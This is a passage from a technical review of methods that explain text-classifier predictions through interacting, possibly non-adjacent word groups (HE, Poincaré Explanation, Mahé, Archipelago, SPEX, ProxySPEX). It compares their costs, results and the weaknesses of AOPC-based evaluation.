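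When the four possible versions of "not interesting" have equal weight, LIME gives "not" a score of −1.5 and "interesting" a score of +0.5. Among the versions without "interesting", the output is always 0, so "not" scores 0. Among those without "not", "interesting" scores +2. Each score has changed by 1.5, and $\phi$ is 3. LIME includes half the interaction in each word's score, so the factor of two disappears in this example.

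Ju and colleagues estimate that the selection leaves about half the copies, which is right for a single word but too high for larger groups. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME first picks at random how many words to keep and then picks the words. If every number from zero to all of the words is equally likely, all $s$ words of a given group are missing from $1/(s+1)$ of the copies. That is about 670 of 2,000 copies for a two-word group and 180 for a ten-word group, so interaction scores probably become less reliable as groups grow.

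Ju and colleagues limit the LIME version to ten layers to reduce computation. This also prevents it from forming the largest groups, but a twenty-word sentence still has about ten separate groups when the program stops, so the tree never has a single group covering the whole text.

Another drawback is that scores from different layers can't be compared, as Ju and colleagues acknowledge, because each layer's scores come from a different linear fit. A tree from the LIME version therefore shows which groups the program joined, but its scores don't reliably show what each join added.

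The two versions can also produce different trees for the same prediction. Ju and colleagues consider this reasonable because leave-one-out and LIME scores mean different things. They show explanations from both versions for several texts but don't measure how often the trees agree.

### What dropping the rule costs

A sentence of 20 words has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and HE scores all of them at the first step. With leave-one-out, these scores stay valid after a join because they depend only on which words are masked, not on how the other words are grouped. Each join therefore adds only the pairs that include the new group, which is 18 pairs after the first join, 17 after the second, and so on down to 1. The total is 190 + 171 = 361 interaction scores, or $(n-1)^2$ for $n$ words.

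If only adjacent groups can join, a 20-word text starts with 19 pairs to score. A new group has at most two neighbours, so each of the first 17 joins adds at most two scores, and the 18th adds one. The total is at most 19 + 34 + 1 = 54 scores, or $3n-6$ for $n$ words. Allowing any two groups to join therefore requires nearly seven times as many scores for 20 words.

The paper counts three model runs for each interaction score, one with $A$ masked, one with $B$ masked and one with both masked, which makes 1,083 runs for 20 words. It estimates that storing the outputs cuts this by about half. The saving can be greater, because each single group needs only one run, and a merged group needs no new run since its two parts have already been masked together. The total is then 382 runs: one on the full text, 20 with a single word masked and 361 with two groups masked. With the connecting rule, the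 total is at most 75.

At this rate, the leave-one-out version needs fewer runs than LIME's 2,000 for texts of up to 45 words. But the number of runs grows with the square of the text's length, and a 200-word review would need 39,601 interaction scores, compared with at most 594 under the rule. Ju and colleagues tested HE on short texts, not on full reviews like those in the HEDGE experiments.

### Results on BERT

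Ju and colleagues explained the predictions of two classifiers built on BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard versions of BERT. The first labelled the sentiment of film-review sentences from SST-2 and was 91.7% accurate. They explained its predictions on all 872 sentences in the development set. The second was trained on MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset that covers several kinds of writing, and was 83.9% accurate. They explained its predictions on 1,000 examples, half from the kinds of writing in the training data and half from other kinds.

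They measured AOPC after masking 10% and 20% of the words, either by replacing them with padding tokens or by deleting them. For most hierarchical methods, they sorted all the groups in the tree by attribution score and masked them from the highest score down, skipping any group with more words than they had left to mask. In a twenty-word sentence, they could mask only two or four words, so the test covers only small groups near the bottom of the tree.

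The table gives the mean of the four results for each dataset and the published average over all eight results. L-Shapley, one of the comparison methods, estimates each word's Shapley value from the words near it.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACD | 35.1 | 60.6 | 47.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 38.7 | 66.3 | 52.5 |
| L-Shapley | 39.3 | 67.6 | 53.5 |
| HEDGE | 39.8 | 69.6 | 54.7 |
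| LIME | 48.0 | 77.1 | 62.5 |
| HE with leave-one-out | 50.5 | 76.6 | 63.6 |
| HE with LIME | 52.6 | 84.3 | 68.5 |

HE improved on leave-one-out by 11.1 percentage points and on LIME by 6.0. Both versions also scored far above HEDGE and ACD, the two methods that follow the connecting rule.

Those two comparisons are weak evidence about the rule itself, because HEDGE and ACD also calculate their attribution scores differently from HE. ACD scored below leave-one-out, which doesn't group words at all. ACD's scoring rules had already done poorly on BERT in Jin and colleagues' tests, which probably explains more of the gap than adjacency does.

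The comparison with plain LIME is also less favourable to HE than the averages suggest. HE with leave-one-out beats plain LIME by only 1.1 points overall and is slightly behind on MNLI, where Ju and colleagues expected distant words to matter most. On that dataset, the choice of attribution method made as much difference as building a hierarchy. HE with LIME beat plain LIME on both datasets, by 7.3 points on MNLI and 4.6 on SST-2.

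That lead depends partly on how they selected the results. Because scores from different layers aren't comparable, they calculated AOPC separately for each layer of the LIME version and reported the best. To compensate, they reported the best of ten runs for plain LIME. It is unclear whether these advantages cancel out. They also don't specify whether they chose one layer for a whole dataset or a different one for each text. Choosing one for each text would help HE more.

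LIME's average rose from 56.2 in the paper's preprint to 62.5 in the published version, while the results for leave-one-out, L-Shapley, ACD and HEDGE stayed the same. This 6.3-point increase is as large as HE's improvement over LIME. Taking the best of ten runs may account for some of the increase, but the published paper doesn't discuss the change.

HE's own results changed much less. The preprint has a single HE row, with an average of 62.8. The surrounding text mentions both a leave-one-out and a LIME version, but the limitations section suggests that the row reports the simpler leave-one-out version. The preprint also used a different rule for selecting words. It divided a group's score equally among its words, and when a group was too large, it picked words from it one at a time. The published leave-one-out version scored 63.6, so the new selection rule seems to have had little effect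 on the average. But HE's lead over plain LIME fell from 6.6 points to 1.1, almost entirely because LIME's score had risen.

### The same scores with and without the rule

Ju and colleagues tested the connecting rule with an ablation that changed only how the method chose which groups to join. They compared joining the strongest pair anywhere in the text, the strongest adjacent pair, and a random pair. All three versions used leave-one-out scores, and the comparison also included plain leave-one-out without groups.

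This is the best evidence in the paper against the connecting rule. The classifier, attribution scores and test are the same in every version, so a difference between unrestricted and adjacent-only merging must come from the groups that each can form. Any advantage that AOPC gives to methods based on erasing words applies to both. The random version checks whether the AOPC rises just because a hierarchy offers more groups to choose from than a list of single words.

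Unrestricted merging consistently beat adjacent-only merging on both datasets, and the two methods beat random merging and plain leave-one-out. Random merging was slightly better than plain leave-one-out on SST-2 and almost no better on MNLI. Ju and colleagues suggest that random groups are more likely to be meaningful in the shorter SST-2 texts. Since adjacent-only merging also beat plain leave-one-out, some of HE's 11.1-point gain comes from grouping words by interaction and would remain under the connecting rule.

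The preprint reports the same ranking with a different measure, the classifier's accuracy after replacing the top-scored words with padding. Accuracy fell faster with unrestricted merging than with adjacent-only merging, on both datasets and for every share of words tested. Ju and colleagues describe this measure as essentially the same as AOPC, but accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes, while AOPC counts every change in probability. The agreement between the two measures is therefore mildly reassuring, although both were tested on the same two tasks.

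It is less clear how much the rule worsens the explanations. Both versions of the paper show the ablation only as a plot and report no significance test. Each dataset has only one trained classifier. The experiment also leaves out the LIME version, which had the highest AOPC, so it doesn't show how much of that version's lead depends on non-adjacent groups.

The number of candidates could also explain some of the difference. In a twenty-word sentence, unrestricted merging picks the strongest of 190 pairs at the first step, and adjacent-only merging picks the strongest of 19. The larger choice might lead to a higher AOPC even if distant pairs were no more informative than adjacent ones. Random merging doesn't control for this, because it doesn't select pairs by strength. A fairer control would draw 19 pairs at random, regardless of distance, and join the strongest. If that did as well as adjacent-only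 merging, most of the advantage of dropping the connecting rule would come from having more pairs to search. The rule would still be why the program missed stronger pairs.

### Displaying groups with gaps

A tree drawn above the sentence quickly becomes hard to read when groups have gaps, because their branches pass over words from other groups. HE instead uses rows. The bottom row shows every word with its attribution score, and each row above it shows only the group formed at that step, with the group's score. Words stay in their original columns, so a gap in the group appears as a gap in the row.

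The preprint shows the rows for a positive review, "A beguiling splash of pastel colors and prankish comedy from Disney." HE first joins "beguiling" and "comedy", which have six words between them. It then adds "splash", "prankish", "A", "colors", "pastel", "from", "of", "and" and "Disney", in that order. Ju and colleagues point out that support for the positive label increased when "pastel colors" was included. But HE added those two words separately, to a group that already had five words. The display never shows "pastel colors" as a phrase with its own score, which a tree of spans could easily do.

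Other examples have more structure. In one MNLI pair, HE first forms the groups "don't know" and "know exactly", then joins them, and the combined group supports the label "contradiction". In another pair, where the model predicts entailment, HE joins "not" in one text with "not" in the other, then "welcome here" in one with "welcome" in the other. These groups show which parts of the two texts the method matched, which is hard to see in a tree of spans.

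The display takes more work to read than an ordinary tree. Each row shows only one of the groups that exist at that step, so the reader has to look in lower rows to find which parts were joined. A full hierarchy for a twenty-word sentence has 19 rows above the words. Ju and colleagues considered the displays easy to read, but they did not test them on people, because they thought a reliable study would have to be very large. Instead, they posted displays for all 3,742 explanations online.

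## Other ways to find non-adjacent groups

HE scores every pair of groups, so the number of model runs it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Two methods from 2024 aim to build a tree faster. Other methods, some older than HE, list the interacting groups instead of building a tree, and most of these let a word appear in several groups.

### Trees from hyperbolic space

A transformer represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Poincaré Explanation (*PE*; Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses these coordinates to move the words into hyperbolic space, where it joins them into a tree. (Qian Chen, the first author, is not one of the Chens who wrote HEDGE and LS-Tree.)

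Hyperbolic space is a curved space in which the available room grows exponentially with distance from any point. The number of branches in a tree also grows exponentially if every branch keeps splitting, so hyperbolic space can hold a large tree with little distortion. PE uses the Poincaré ball, which fits all of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1. A point at ordinary distance $r$ from the centre has a hyperbolic distance of $\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$. This is 1.1 at $r = 0.5$, 2.9 at $r = 0.9$ and 5.3 at $r = 0.99$, and the edge is infinitely far away.

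The method has four steps:

1. Train two projections that map embeddings into such a ball. One places each text near a point that represents its label. The other places words so that the squared distance between two of them matches the number of links between them in a dependency parse, and a word's squared distance from the centre matches its depth in the parse.
2. Remove each word in turn and record the drop in the predicted label's probability as that word's contribution.
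3. Give every pair of words a weight.
4. Join the pair with the lowest weight, calculate weights for the new group, and repeat until the tree is complete.

The weight of words $i$ and $j$ is

$$e_{ij} = -c(i,j) + \alpha_1\, d(i,j) + \tfrac12\,\alpha_2\,(h_i + h_j),$$

where $c(i,j)$ is the contribution of the pair, $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the words in the label space, and $h_i$ is the distance of word $i$ from the centre of the grammar space. The settings $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ lie between 0 and 0.5. PE therefore starts with words that contribute a lot, lie close together in the label space and stand near the top of the parse. The formula ignores whether the words are adjacent.

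This procedure resembles the standard way to find a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points without a loop. A program goes through the links from lowest weight to highest and adds each one unless it would close a loop. The order in which it adds them gives the hierarchy.

It isn't clear that these trees show interactions. Qian Chen and colleagues call the contribution in step 2 an estimate of the Shapley value, but it is plain leave-one-out, which gave different scores for "not interesting". They give the formula only for single words. If the contribution of a pair is the drop from removing both words, then

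$$c(i,j) = c(i) + c(j) - \text{interaction}(i,j),$$

with the interaction measured while the other words are visible. A positive interaction then makes PE less likely to join the two words. In the invented classifier for "Nobody was really bored", removing "Nobody" and "bored" lowers the output by only 0.5. Removing "Nobody" and "was" leaves "really bored" and lowers it by 3.5, more than any other pair. If the distances had no weight, PE would join "Nobody" to "was", a word with no effect, where HE joins it to "bored". If the program instead adds the two separate contributions, the weight contains no interaction at all.

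The proof that PE finds the best possible tree is also flawed. It multiplies each pair's weight by the number of words in the smallest group that contains both, adds up the results, and treats the tree with the lowest total as the best. But PE joins the pair with the lowest weight first, which can give the highest total. For example, if the pairs among three words have weights of 1, 2 and 3, joining the pair with weight 1 first gives 2×1 + 3×2 + 3×3 = 17, the highest total of any tree, while joining the pair with weight 3 first gives 2×3 + 3×1 + 3×2 = 15. The formula suits weights that measure similarity, where a high weight means that two words belong together, but in PE a low weight means that they do. Joining the lowest weight first is still a sensible way to cluster words.

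The published examples contain groups with gaps. In a negative review that ends "lacking the slightest bit of wit or charm", PE joined "slightest" and "wit", then added "lacking". HE with leave-one-out joined "combination" and "animation", which appear earlier in the sentence, then added "lacking". Grammar can also change the tree. For the question "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?", PE grouped "center" with "temperature" and "earth" when $\alpha_2$ was 0.5, but not when it was 0. Qian Chen and colleagues regard this as an improvement. But the grammar projection learned its distances from a collection of parsed sentences, so the change reflects English grammar, and the classifier may not combine those words.

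They tested PE on a BERT classifier for each of three datasets: Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, TREC questions sorted by the kind of answer they need, and Yelp reviews. The table shows their AOPC results in percentage points, averaged over masking and deleting 10% and 20% of the words, along with the time to build one tree on Yelp.

| Method | Rotten Tomatoes | TREC | Yelp | Seconds per Yelp text |
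|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 12.5 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 70.3 |
| HE with leave-one-out | 9.0 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| HE with LIME | 13.5 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 20.4 |
| PE | 33.3 | 19.8 | 12.6 | 2.2 |

PE was about seven times as fast as HE with leave-one-out and nine times as fast as HE with LIME. It was also roughly four times as fast as either version of HE on the larger BERT and about eight times as fast on a small T5 model. According to Qian Chen and colleagues, PE builds the hierarchy in time proportional to $n^2 \log n$ for $n$ words, compared with $n^3$ for HE. The measured times cover only building the tree, and explaining a new classifier also requires training the projections.

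The AOPC results are much harder to accept. HE with leave-one-out scored 9.0 on Rotten Tomatoes, but Ju and colleagues reported 50.5 for it on the film-review sentences of SST-2. Their figure for plain leave-one-out, 38.7, is higher than PE's 33.3. The classifiers differ, but that difference seems too small to explain a fivefold drop. The gap was much narrower on the larger BERT, where HE with leave-one-out reached 34.2 at 10% of the words and PE reached 47.2. In addition, the test ranks single words by their leave-one-out contribution, adjusted for two distances, without using the tree. On TREC, leaving out the contribution hurt the results more than leaving out either distance. The experiment gives good reason to think that PE is fast, but it doesn't show that PE groups words better than HE.

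Nie, Xiao and colleagues also prioritised speed in *Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models* (2024). Their method, HETSG, finds an important position in the text and then determines the direction of the interaction from there, without checking every combination of words. They report that it was faster than the methods they compared it with on six datasets and three models. The abstract doesn't specify whether HETSG can group non-adjacent words. If "direction" means a choice between the left and right neighbour, it follows the connecting rule.

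### Two groups that share a word

Even a tree without the connecting rule can't show every combination. In "not good or interesting", "not" reverses both "good" and "interesting", so the natural groups are "not good" and "not … interesting". A tree can't contain both because they share "not". Each join uses up two whole groups, so any two groups in a tree are either separate or nested. Once "not" has joined "good", "interesting" can join only the whole pair.

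Suppose a classifier outputs +2 for "good", +2 for "interesting" and +4 for both, and that "not" has an interaction of −3 with each. The full phrase then gets 4 − 3 − 3 = −2. A tree can show "not good" with a score of −1, "interesting" with +2 and the whole phrase with −2. A reader can work out that "interesting" has an interaction of −3 with the pair "not good", but cannot tell whether it interacts with "not", with "good" or with both. HE gives both pairs with "not" the same interaction score, so the program has to break a tie to choose which one appears in the tree.

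The limit is stricter for longer texts. A twenty-word text has 190 possible pairs, but a single tree can show at most ten of them as two-word groups. Trees supplied by a parser and PE have the same limit.

### A small network fitted to one text

Four years before Ju and colleagues named the connecting rule, Tsang, Sun and colleagues allowed groups of non-adjacent words in *Can I trust you more?* (2018). Their method, Mahé, fits LIME's linear formula to 5,000 altered copies of the text, then looks for groups of words that could account for the formula's errors.

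To find these groups, Mahé trains a small neural network to predict the classifier's outputs for the 5,000 copies. A network of this kind can make words interact only by feeding them into the same hidden unit, one of the places where it bends its input. Mahé therefore looks for units in the first layer that receive large weights from several words. Training penalises large weights, which pushes unneeded connections toward zero. The program ranks the groups it finds and adds them to the explanation one at a time:

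$$\hat v(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i + \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(S \cap I_k).$$

Here $S$ is the set of words present, $b$ and $w_i$ come from the linear formula, $I_k$ is the $k$-th group, and $g_k$ is another small network that receives only the words in that group. Mahé stops adding groups when they no longer improve the predictions enough.

Tsang and colleagues call the result hierarchical because it has levels, with single words at the bottom and one interaction at each level above. But a new group doesn't have to contain the earlier ones, and two groups may overlap. For example, "not … good" and "not … interesting" could occupy separate levels.

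For "the film is really not so much bad as bland", the linear formula explained 62% of the variation in an LSTM's outputs. Adding the group "not, bad" raised this to 75%, and adding "not, bad, bland" raised it to 92%. In a longer review, the first group was "charming, enjoyable", two words separated by fourteen others, and it raised the share from 61% to 86%. These percentages are more informative about the groups than a coloured display because they measure how much each group helps to reproduce the classifier's behaviour.

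The average results were similar. On the SST test sentences where Mahé found interactions, the linear formula had a mean squared error of 0.101, which fell to 0.056 with one interaction and to 0.024 with all of them. Tsang and colleagues also showed each of 40 sentences to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For 65% of the sentences, most of the workers preferred an explanation that grouped the interacting words over LIME's separate word scores. The sentences were selected to have 5 to 12 words, a correct prediction, and a group score with a different sign from LIME's word scores, which favours cases where a group looks helpful.

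Their other experiment tests whether an interaction is a stable part of the classifier. They searched film reviews for pairs of words that they had found to interact using Mahé, with any number of words in between. "Not" and "good" interacted in 213 sentences, and the effect was negative in 96.7% of them. The average gap between the two words was 1.4 words, compared with 5.5 for "bad" and "worst". Tsang and colleagues then retrained the LSTM to reverse an interaction in a single sentence. The interaction almost always reversed in the other sentences too, and test accuracy fell by an average of 1.5%. This is good evidence that an LSTM can learn an interaction that doesn't depend on the exact distance between two words.

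Mahé has two main drawbacks. Its small network may find the wrong groups, as its designers acknowledge, and training that network takes time. The designers recommend using fewer than 100 words or other inputs so that it can finish in under 40 seconds.

Overlap also makes the scores ambiguous. If the explanation contains both "not, bad" and "not, bad, bland", the larger group's network can reproduce anything the smaller group's network does. Part of an effect can therefore move from one group to the other without changing the predictions. Mahé reduces the problem by fitting the word scores first and keeping them fixed, but the split between overlapping groups can still vary.

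### Testing every pair in two settings

Two of Mahé's designers addressed this ambiguity in Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, named after the isolated "islands" of words it produces. Archipelago calculates the four-term interaction $I_{ij}$ for every pair of words twice, once with all the other words visible and once with all of them masked. The strength of the pair is the average of the two squares:

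$$\omega_{ij} = \tfrac12\bigl[\,I_{ij}(\text{others visible})^2 + I_{ij}(\text{others masked})^2\,\bigr].$$

HE with leave-one-out uses the setting where the other words are visible. Masking the other words gives the definition of an interaction given at the start. For $n$ words, the two settings together require $n^2 + n + 2$ runs of the model, or 422 for a twenty-word text, which is slightly more than HE needs.

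The program keeps the strongest pairs and merges any that share a word. It then scores each group by running the model on that group alone and subtracting the model's output when every word is masked.

Archipelago can distinguish the pair classifier from the triple classifier. The pair classifier needs only a and c, so those two words have an interaction of 3 whether the remaining word is visible or masked, and the other pairs have none. Archipelago reports the group {a, c}. For the triple classifier, every pair has an interaction of 3 when the remaining word is visible and 0 when it is masked. All three pairs therefore have a strength of 4.5, and Archipelago merges them into {a, b, c}.

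But merging prevents Archipelago from solving the overlap problem. In "not good or interesting", it correctly finds both pairs that contain "not", each with a strength of 9, but its final explanation combines them into a single group with a score of −2. Tsang and colleagues merge overlapping groups to keep the display compact and give each group one definite score. If the groups don't interact with one another, their scores also add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the masked text.

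They evaluated the scores on a BERT classifier trained on SST, using the same measures as Jin and colleagues but only on the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores. Archipelago's correlation with human sentiment ratings for phrases was 0.84, compared with 0.79 for SOC and 0.74 for SCD. For words, its correlation with the coefficients of a linear classifier was 0.81, compared with 0.77 and 0.71. The SST phrases come from parse trees and are all spans, so the test doesn't cover groups with gaps or the procedure that finds them. Archipelago's scoring formula is close to Direct Feed, except that it leaves placeholders where the other words were, so it may share Direct Feed's weakness on fragments.

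Tsang and colleagues tested the search for pairs on four artificial functions of 40 inputs with known interactions. Archipelago ranked the pairs perfectly on all four, while most of the other methods did little better than chance on three of them. They had built those three around the two settings that Archipelago checks, so its success there was expected. On real SST sentences, adding the second setting changed the list of strongest pairs a lot, but adding a third, with a random selection of the other words visible, changed it much less. This supports stopping at two settings, but it doesn't show that the pairs are the right ones. Their examples from SST include a link between distant pieces of words, "lou-sy" and "un".

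Researchers still compare newer methods with Archipelago. *H-Sets* (2026), which finds interacting sets of image regions, limits both methods to five sets per image in its comparison.

### Searching among hundreds of inputs

Checking all pairs of words takes a lot of computation for long texts, and checking all larger groups becomes infeasible. A thousand words have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. *SPEX* avoids checking every group by assuming that only a few matter and that most of these are small.

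It describes the model's output with Fourier coefficients. Every group of words $T$ has one coefficient,

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S),$$

where $S$ runs over all selections of the $n$ words. The sign is positive if $S$ and $T$ share an even number of words. For "not interesting", the coefficient of the pair is (0 − 0 − 2 − 1)/4 = −0.75, a quarter of the true interaction. All the coefficients together reproduce the model's output for every selection, so a short list of the large ones should reproduce it approximately.

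SPEX finds that list with a technique from digital communication. Its masks work as if eight switches controlled which words are visible. The program connects each word to a random selection of the switches and leaves the word visible when an odd number of its switches are on. The switches have 256 settings, and the model runs once for each. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and every coefficient of the full text goes into exactly one of them. Since few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.

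The program still has to identify the group that coefficient belongs to. It chooses some words, switches them between visible and masked in all 256 masks, and runs the model again. Each coefficient keeps its size, but its sign changes if the switched words include an odd number of the words in its group. For the group "never fails", switching only "never" changes the sign, but switching both words does not. After enough repeats, the pattern of signs identifies the group.

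An error-correcting code, of the kind that protects data on a noisy line, tells SPEX which words to reverse. To find groups of up to about five words, it needs about $5 \log_2 n$ repeats. The program does all this with three random sets of switch connections. When it identifies a coefficient in one of them, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in the others, which can leave a single large coefficient where there had been two. The total is about

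$$3 \times 256 \times 5\log_2 n = 3{,}840 \log_2 n$$

runs, or 25,500 for a hundred words and 38,300 for a thousand. Making the text ten times longer adds only half as many runs again.

The result is a flat list in which groups may overlap and have gaps. For "not good or interesting", both pairs that contain "not" would appear with a coefficient of −0.75. The coefficients need some care, because the triple classifier also gives each pair a coefficient of 0.375. A formula converts them to interactions measured with every other word masked. For a pair in the triple classifier, we add the triple's coefficient of −0.375 to the pair's 0.375 and multiply by 4, which gives 0, as it should.

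The researchers tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured how well the list predicted the model's output for 10,000 random selections of the input, each with about half the words hidden. High faithfulness here means that the list describes the model well on such texts, but the model may behave differently on texts closer to the original.

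One of their case studies shows why groups with gaps can be useful. They gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model toward the wrong answer. This suggests that it was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. A method that groups only adjacent words would need a span covering most of the story to include all four words.

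On HotpotQA, SPEX treated each sentence as a single input feature. For one input of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. Across the dataset, the researchers measured what share of the sentences in the top ten interactions had been marked by people. That tests whether the sentences are relevant, but not whether the model combined them. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises the related concern that the human annotations are a flat set and so may not be a suitable standard for interactions. The paper considers SPEX easy to transfer to other models but notes that it has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

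*ProxySPEX* reduces the number of runs by exploiting the fact that large interactions tend to come with smaller ones among the same words. *ProxySPEX* calls this pattern "hierarchical" but doesn't build a tree of groups. The method runs the model on random subsets of the input and trains gradient boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. A decision tree splits on one word and then on another within each branch, so it readily finds large interactions through smaller ones. The method then converts the trees into exact Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve the accuracy of the prediction on film reviews and captioned images.

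In the tests, ProxySPEX used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs on reviews and passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and images with captions. Its predictions of the model's output were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of a linear formula without interactions. It matched SPEX on film reviews and captioned images with about a tenth of the runs, but it was only three to five times as fast, partly because training the trees takes time.

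ProxySPEX does worse when a large interaction occurs without smaller ones among the same words. Suppose a text contains two negations that cancel out, so that a classifier outputs +1 if both or neither are visible and −1 if only one is. If the second negation is visible half the time, the average output is 0 whether or not the first is visible. Splitting on either word alone therefore doesn't improve a decision tree's predictions, although the pair completely determines the output. Simulations in the ProxySPEX paper confirmed that boosted trees have trouble with functions of this kind. SPEX should find the pair because it doesn't depend on the smaller interactions.

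The formulas for the number of runs show which method is affordable for a short sentence and which for a full review:

| Method | Runs for 20 words | Runs for 200 words | Groups may overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HE with leave-one-out | 382 | 39,802 | Only if nested |
| Mahé | 5,000 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Archipelago | 422 | 40,202 | No |
| SPEX | about 16,600 | about 29,400 | Yes |
| ProxySPEX | about 170 to 690 | about 3,100 to 12,200 | Yes |

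For a single sentence, HE and Archipelago can check every pair in a few hundred runs, and SPEX would be wasteful. At 200 words, ProxySPEX needs far fewer runs than any method that checks all pairs, and it can also find larger groups. Mahé always uses 5,000 copies, which have to cover many more possible groups as the text grows. None of these tests appears to compare all five methods on the same classifier, so the table shows how many runs each method needs, not how accurate it is. A list of 200 overlapping groups is also harder to read than a tree, and the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers both call for better ways to display such lists.

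All of these methods explain a classifier that is already trained. Yan, Gui and He (2022) instead built HINT, a classifier that explains its own predictions. Its explanations use topics, which are sets of related words associated with a label, rather than groups of words from the sentence. A topic can include words from anywhere in a text, adjacent or not, but HINT can't explain another model's predictions.

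## How far the comparisons can be trusted, and the case for adjacency

Most of the evidence for dropping the connecting rule comes from AOPC results. A large fall in probability may mean that the explanation is faithful, or that the explanation method and the test remove words in the same way.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021), two years before they published HE, that tests of this kind are themselves attribution methods. Deleting one word and recording the fall in probability gives that word's leave-one-out score. AOPC therefore measures how well one attribution method agrees with another, and nobody has shown that the method used as the standard is faithful.

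They demonstrated the problem on a BERT classifier trained on SST-2. Leave-one-out scores a word by deleting it. Marg averages over the words that BERT predicts as likely replacements. HEDGE scores a span by padding everything outside it. The table gives each method's AOPC when the test removed words in different ways. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Delete top words | Replace top words with likely ones | Pad unimportant words |
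|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method won the test that most resembled its own procedure. HEDGE came last in the other two, probably because its score measures the effect of a span alone, not the effect of removing it. HE therefore leads HEDGE on AOPC partly because the two methods measure different effects of the same words.

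HE with leave-one-out is even closer to the test, because it scores a group by how much the probability falls when padding replaces that group. If the top group uses up the whole allowance of words, its attribution score and the text's padding AOPC are equal. In the HE paper, Ju and colleagues tried to limit this problem by testing both padding and deletion, and by using existing attribution scores instead of inventing new ones that might suit the test. The problem affects their comparison of unrestricted and adjacent-only merging less, because both versions use leave-one-out scores. That comparison shows that masking small groups of separated words can lower BERT's confidence more than masking the groups that adjacent-only merging finds, but it doesn't show that the separated words interact.

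### Words that work together and words that duplicate each other

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) describes two toy models that make this clearer. Each takes four words and outputs 1 when all are present. The AND model adds 0.7 if words 1 and 2 are both present, and 0.3 if words 3 and 4 are both present. The OR model adds the same amount for each pair if at least one of its words is present.

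Edin and colleagues used these models to show that the best possible AOPC depends on the classifier. Averaged over masking one, two, three and four words, it is 0.925 for the AND model and 0.6 for the OR model. The models also expose a problem for anyone comparing groups. Words 1 and 2 interact in both models and words 1 and 3 in neither, so a good explanation should group 1 with 2. These are the results for each pair:

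| Pair | AND: fall when masked | AND: output when kept alone | OR: fall when masked | OR: output when kept alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

When two words are masked, AOPC scores the wrong pair higher in the AND model. Once word 1 is masked, masking word 2 changes nothing, so masking a word from the other pair instead gives a higher score. In the OR model, where either word is enough, AOPC scores the right pair higher.

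The same thing happens in "Nobody was really bored". Masking "Nobody" alone lowers the invented classifier's output by 3.5, but masking both "Nobody" and "bored" lowers it by only 0.5. HE finds the right pair, but a test that masks both words would make the pair look unimportant. AOPC is therefore a poor test of explanations for long-distance negations, which seem to need non-adjacent groups most. Words that duplicate each other, like "superb" and "brilliant", more easily explain HE's lead over plain leave-one-out, though the published averages don't separate these cases from negations.

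Duplication is still a good reason to allow gaps within a group, since a text rarely repeats its evidence in adjacent words. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) raises the same issue for long visual documents. If a fact appears more than once in the input, the model can give the same answer after one copy is masked, so a test that hides one region at a time would treat real evidence as irrelevant.

Many evaluations pair AOPC with a sufficiency test, which keeps only the top-scored words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses both kinds of test on six models. The sufficiency test alone identifies the right pair in the AND model but the wrong one in the OR model. Using both tests provides more information than using either alone, but neither measures interaction directly.

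An explanation can also score well while missing context. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that integrated gradients caused large falls in accuracy on a hate-speech dataset by picking out a few explicit terms, while overlooking words that mattered through their context. The paper proposes a competing method, so this isn't a neutral comparison, but the problem is plausible. A sentiment explanation could likewise score well by finding "terrible" while missing a distant "hardly".

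Comparisons between classifiers need even more care. On the same short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest achievable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Such differences could explain part of the gap between HE's AOPC of 50.5 on SST-2 and 9.0 on Rotten Tomatoes in the PE experiments. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each result so that 0 is the lowest achievable value and 1 the highest. Rescaling often changed the ranking of models but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. This supports comparing HE with LIME on a single BERT classifier, although none of the eight methods they tested groups words.

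### Turning a tree into a list of words

AOPC needs a list of words to mask, but a hierarchy contains overlapping scores for words and groups. The rule for converting the hierarchy into a list can determine the result.

Suppose a classifier scores the ten-word text "superb acting and a brilliant script lift a decent story" by adding 2 if "superb" or "brilliant" is present, 0.5 for "decent" and 0.3 for "lift", for a total of 2.8. HE with leave-one-out joins "superb" and "brilliant" first. Each scores 0 alone, because the other remains when one is masked, but the pair scores 2.

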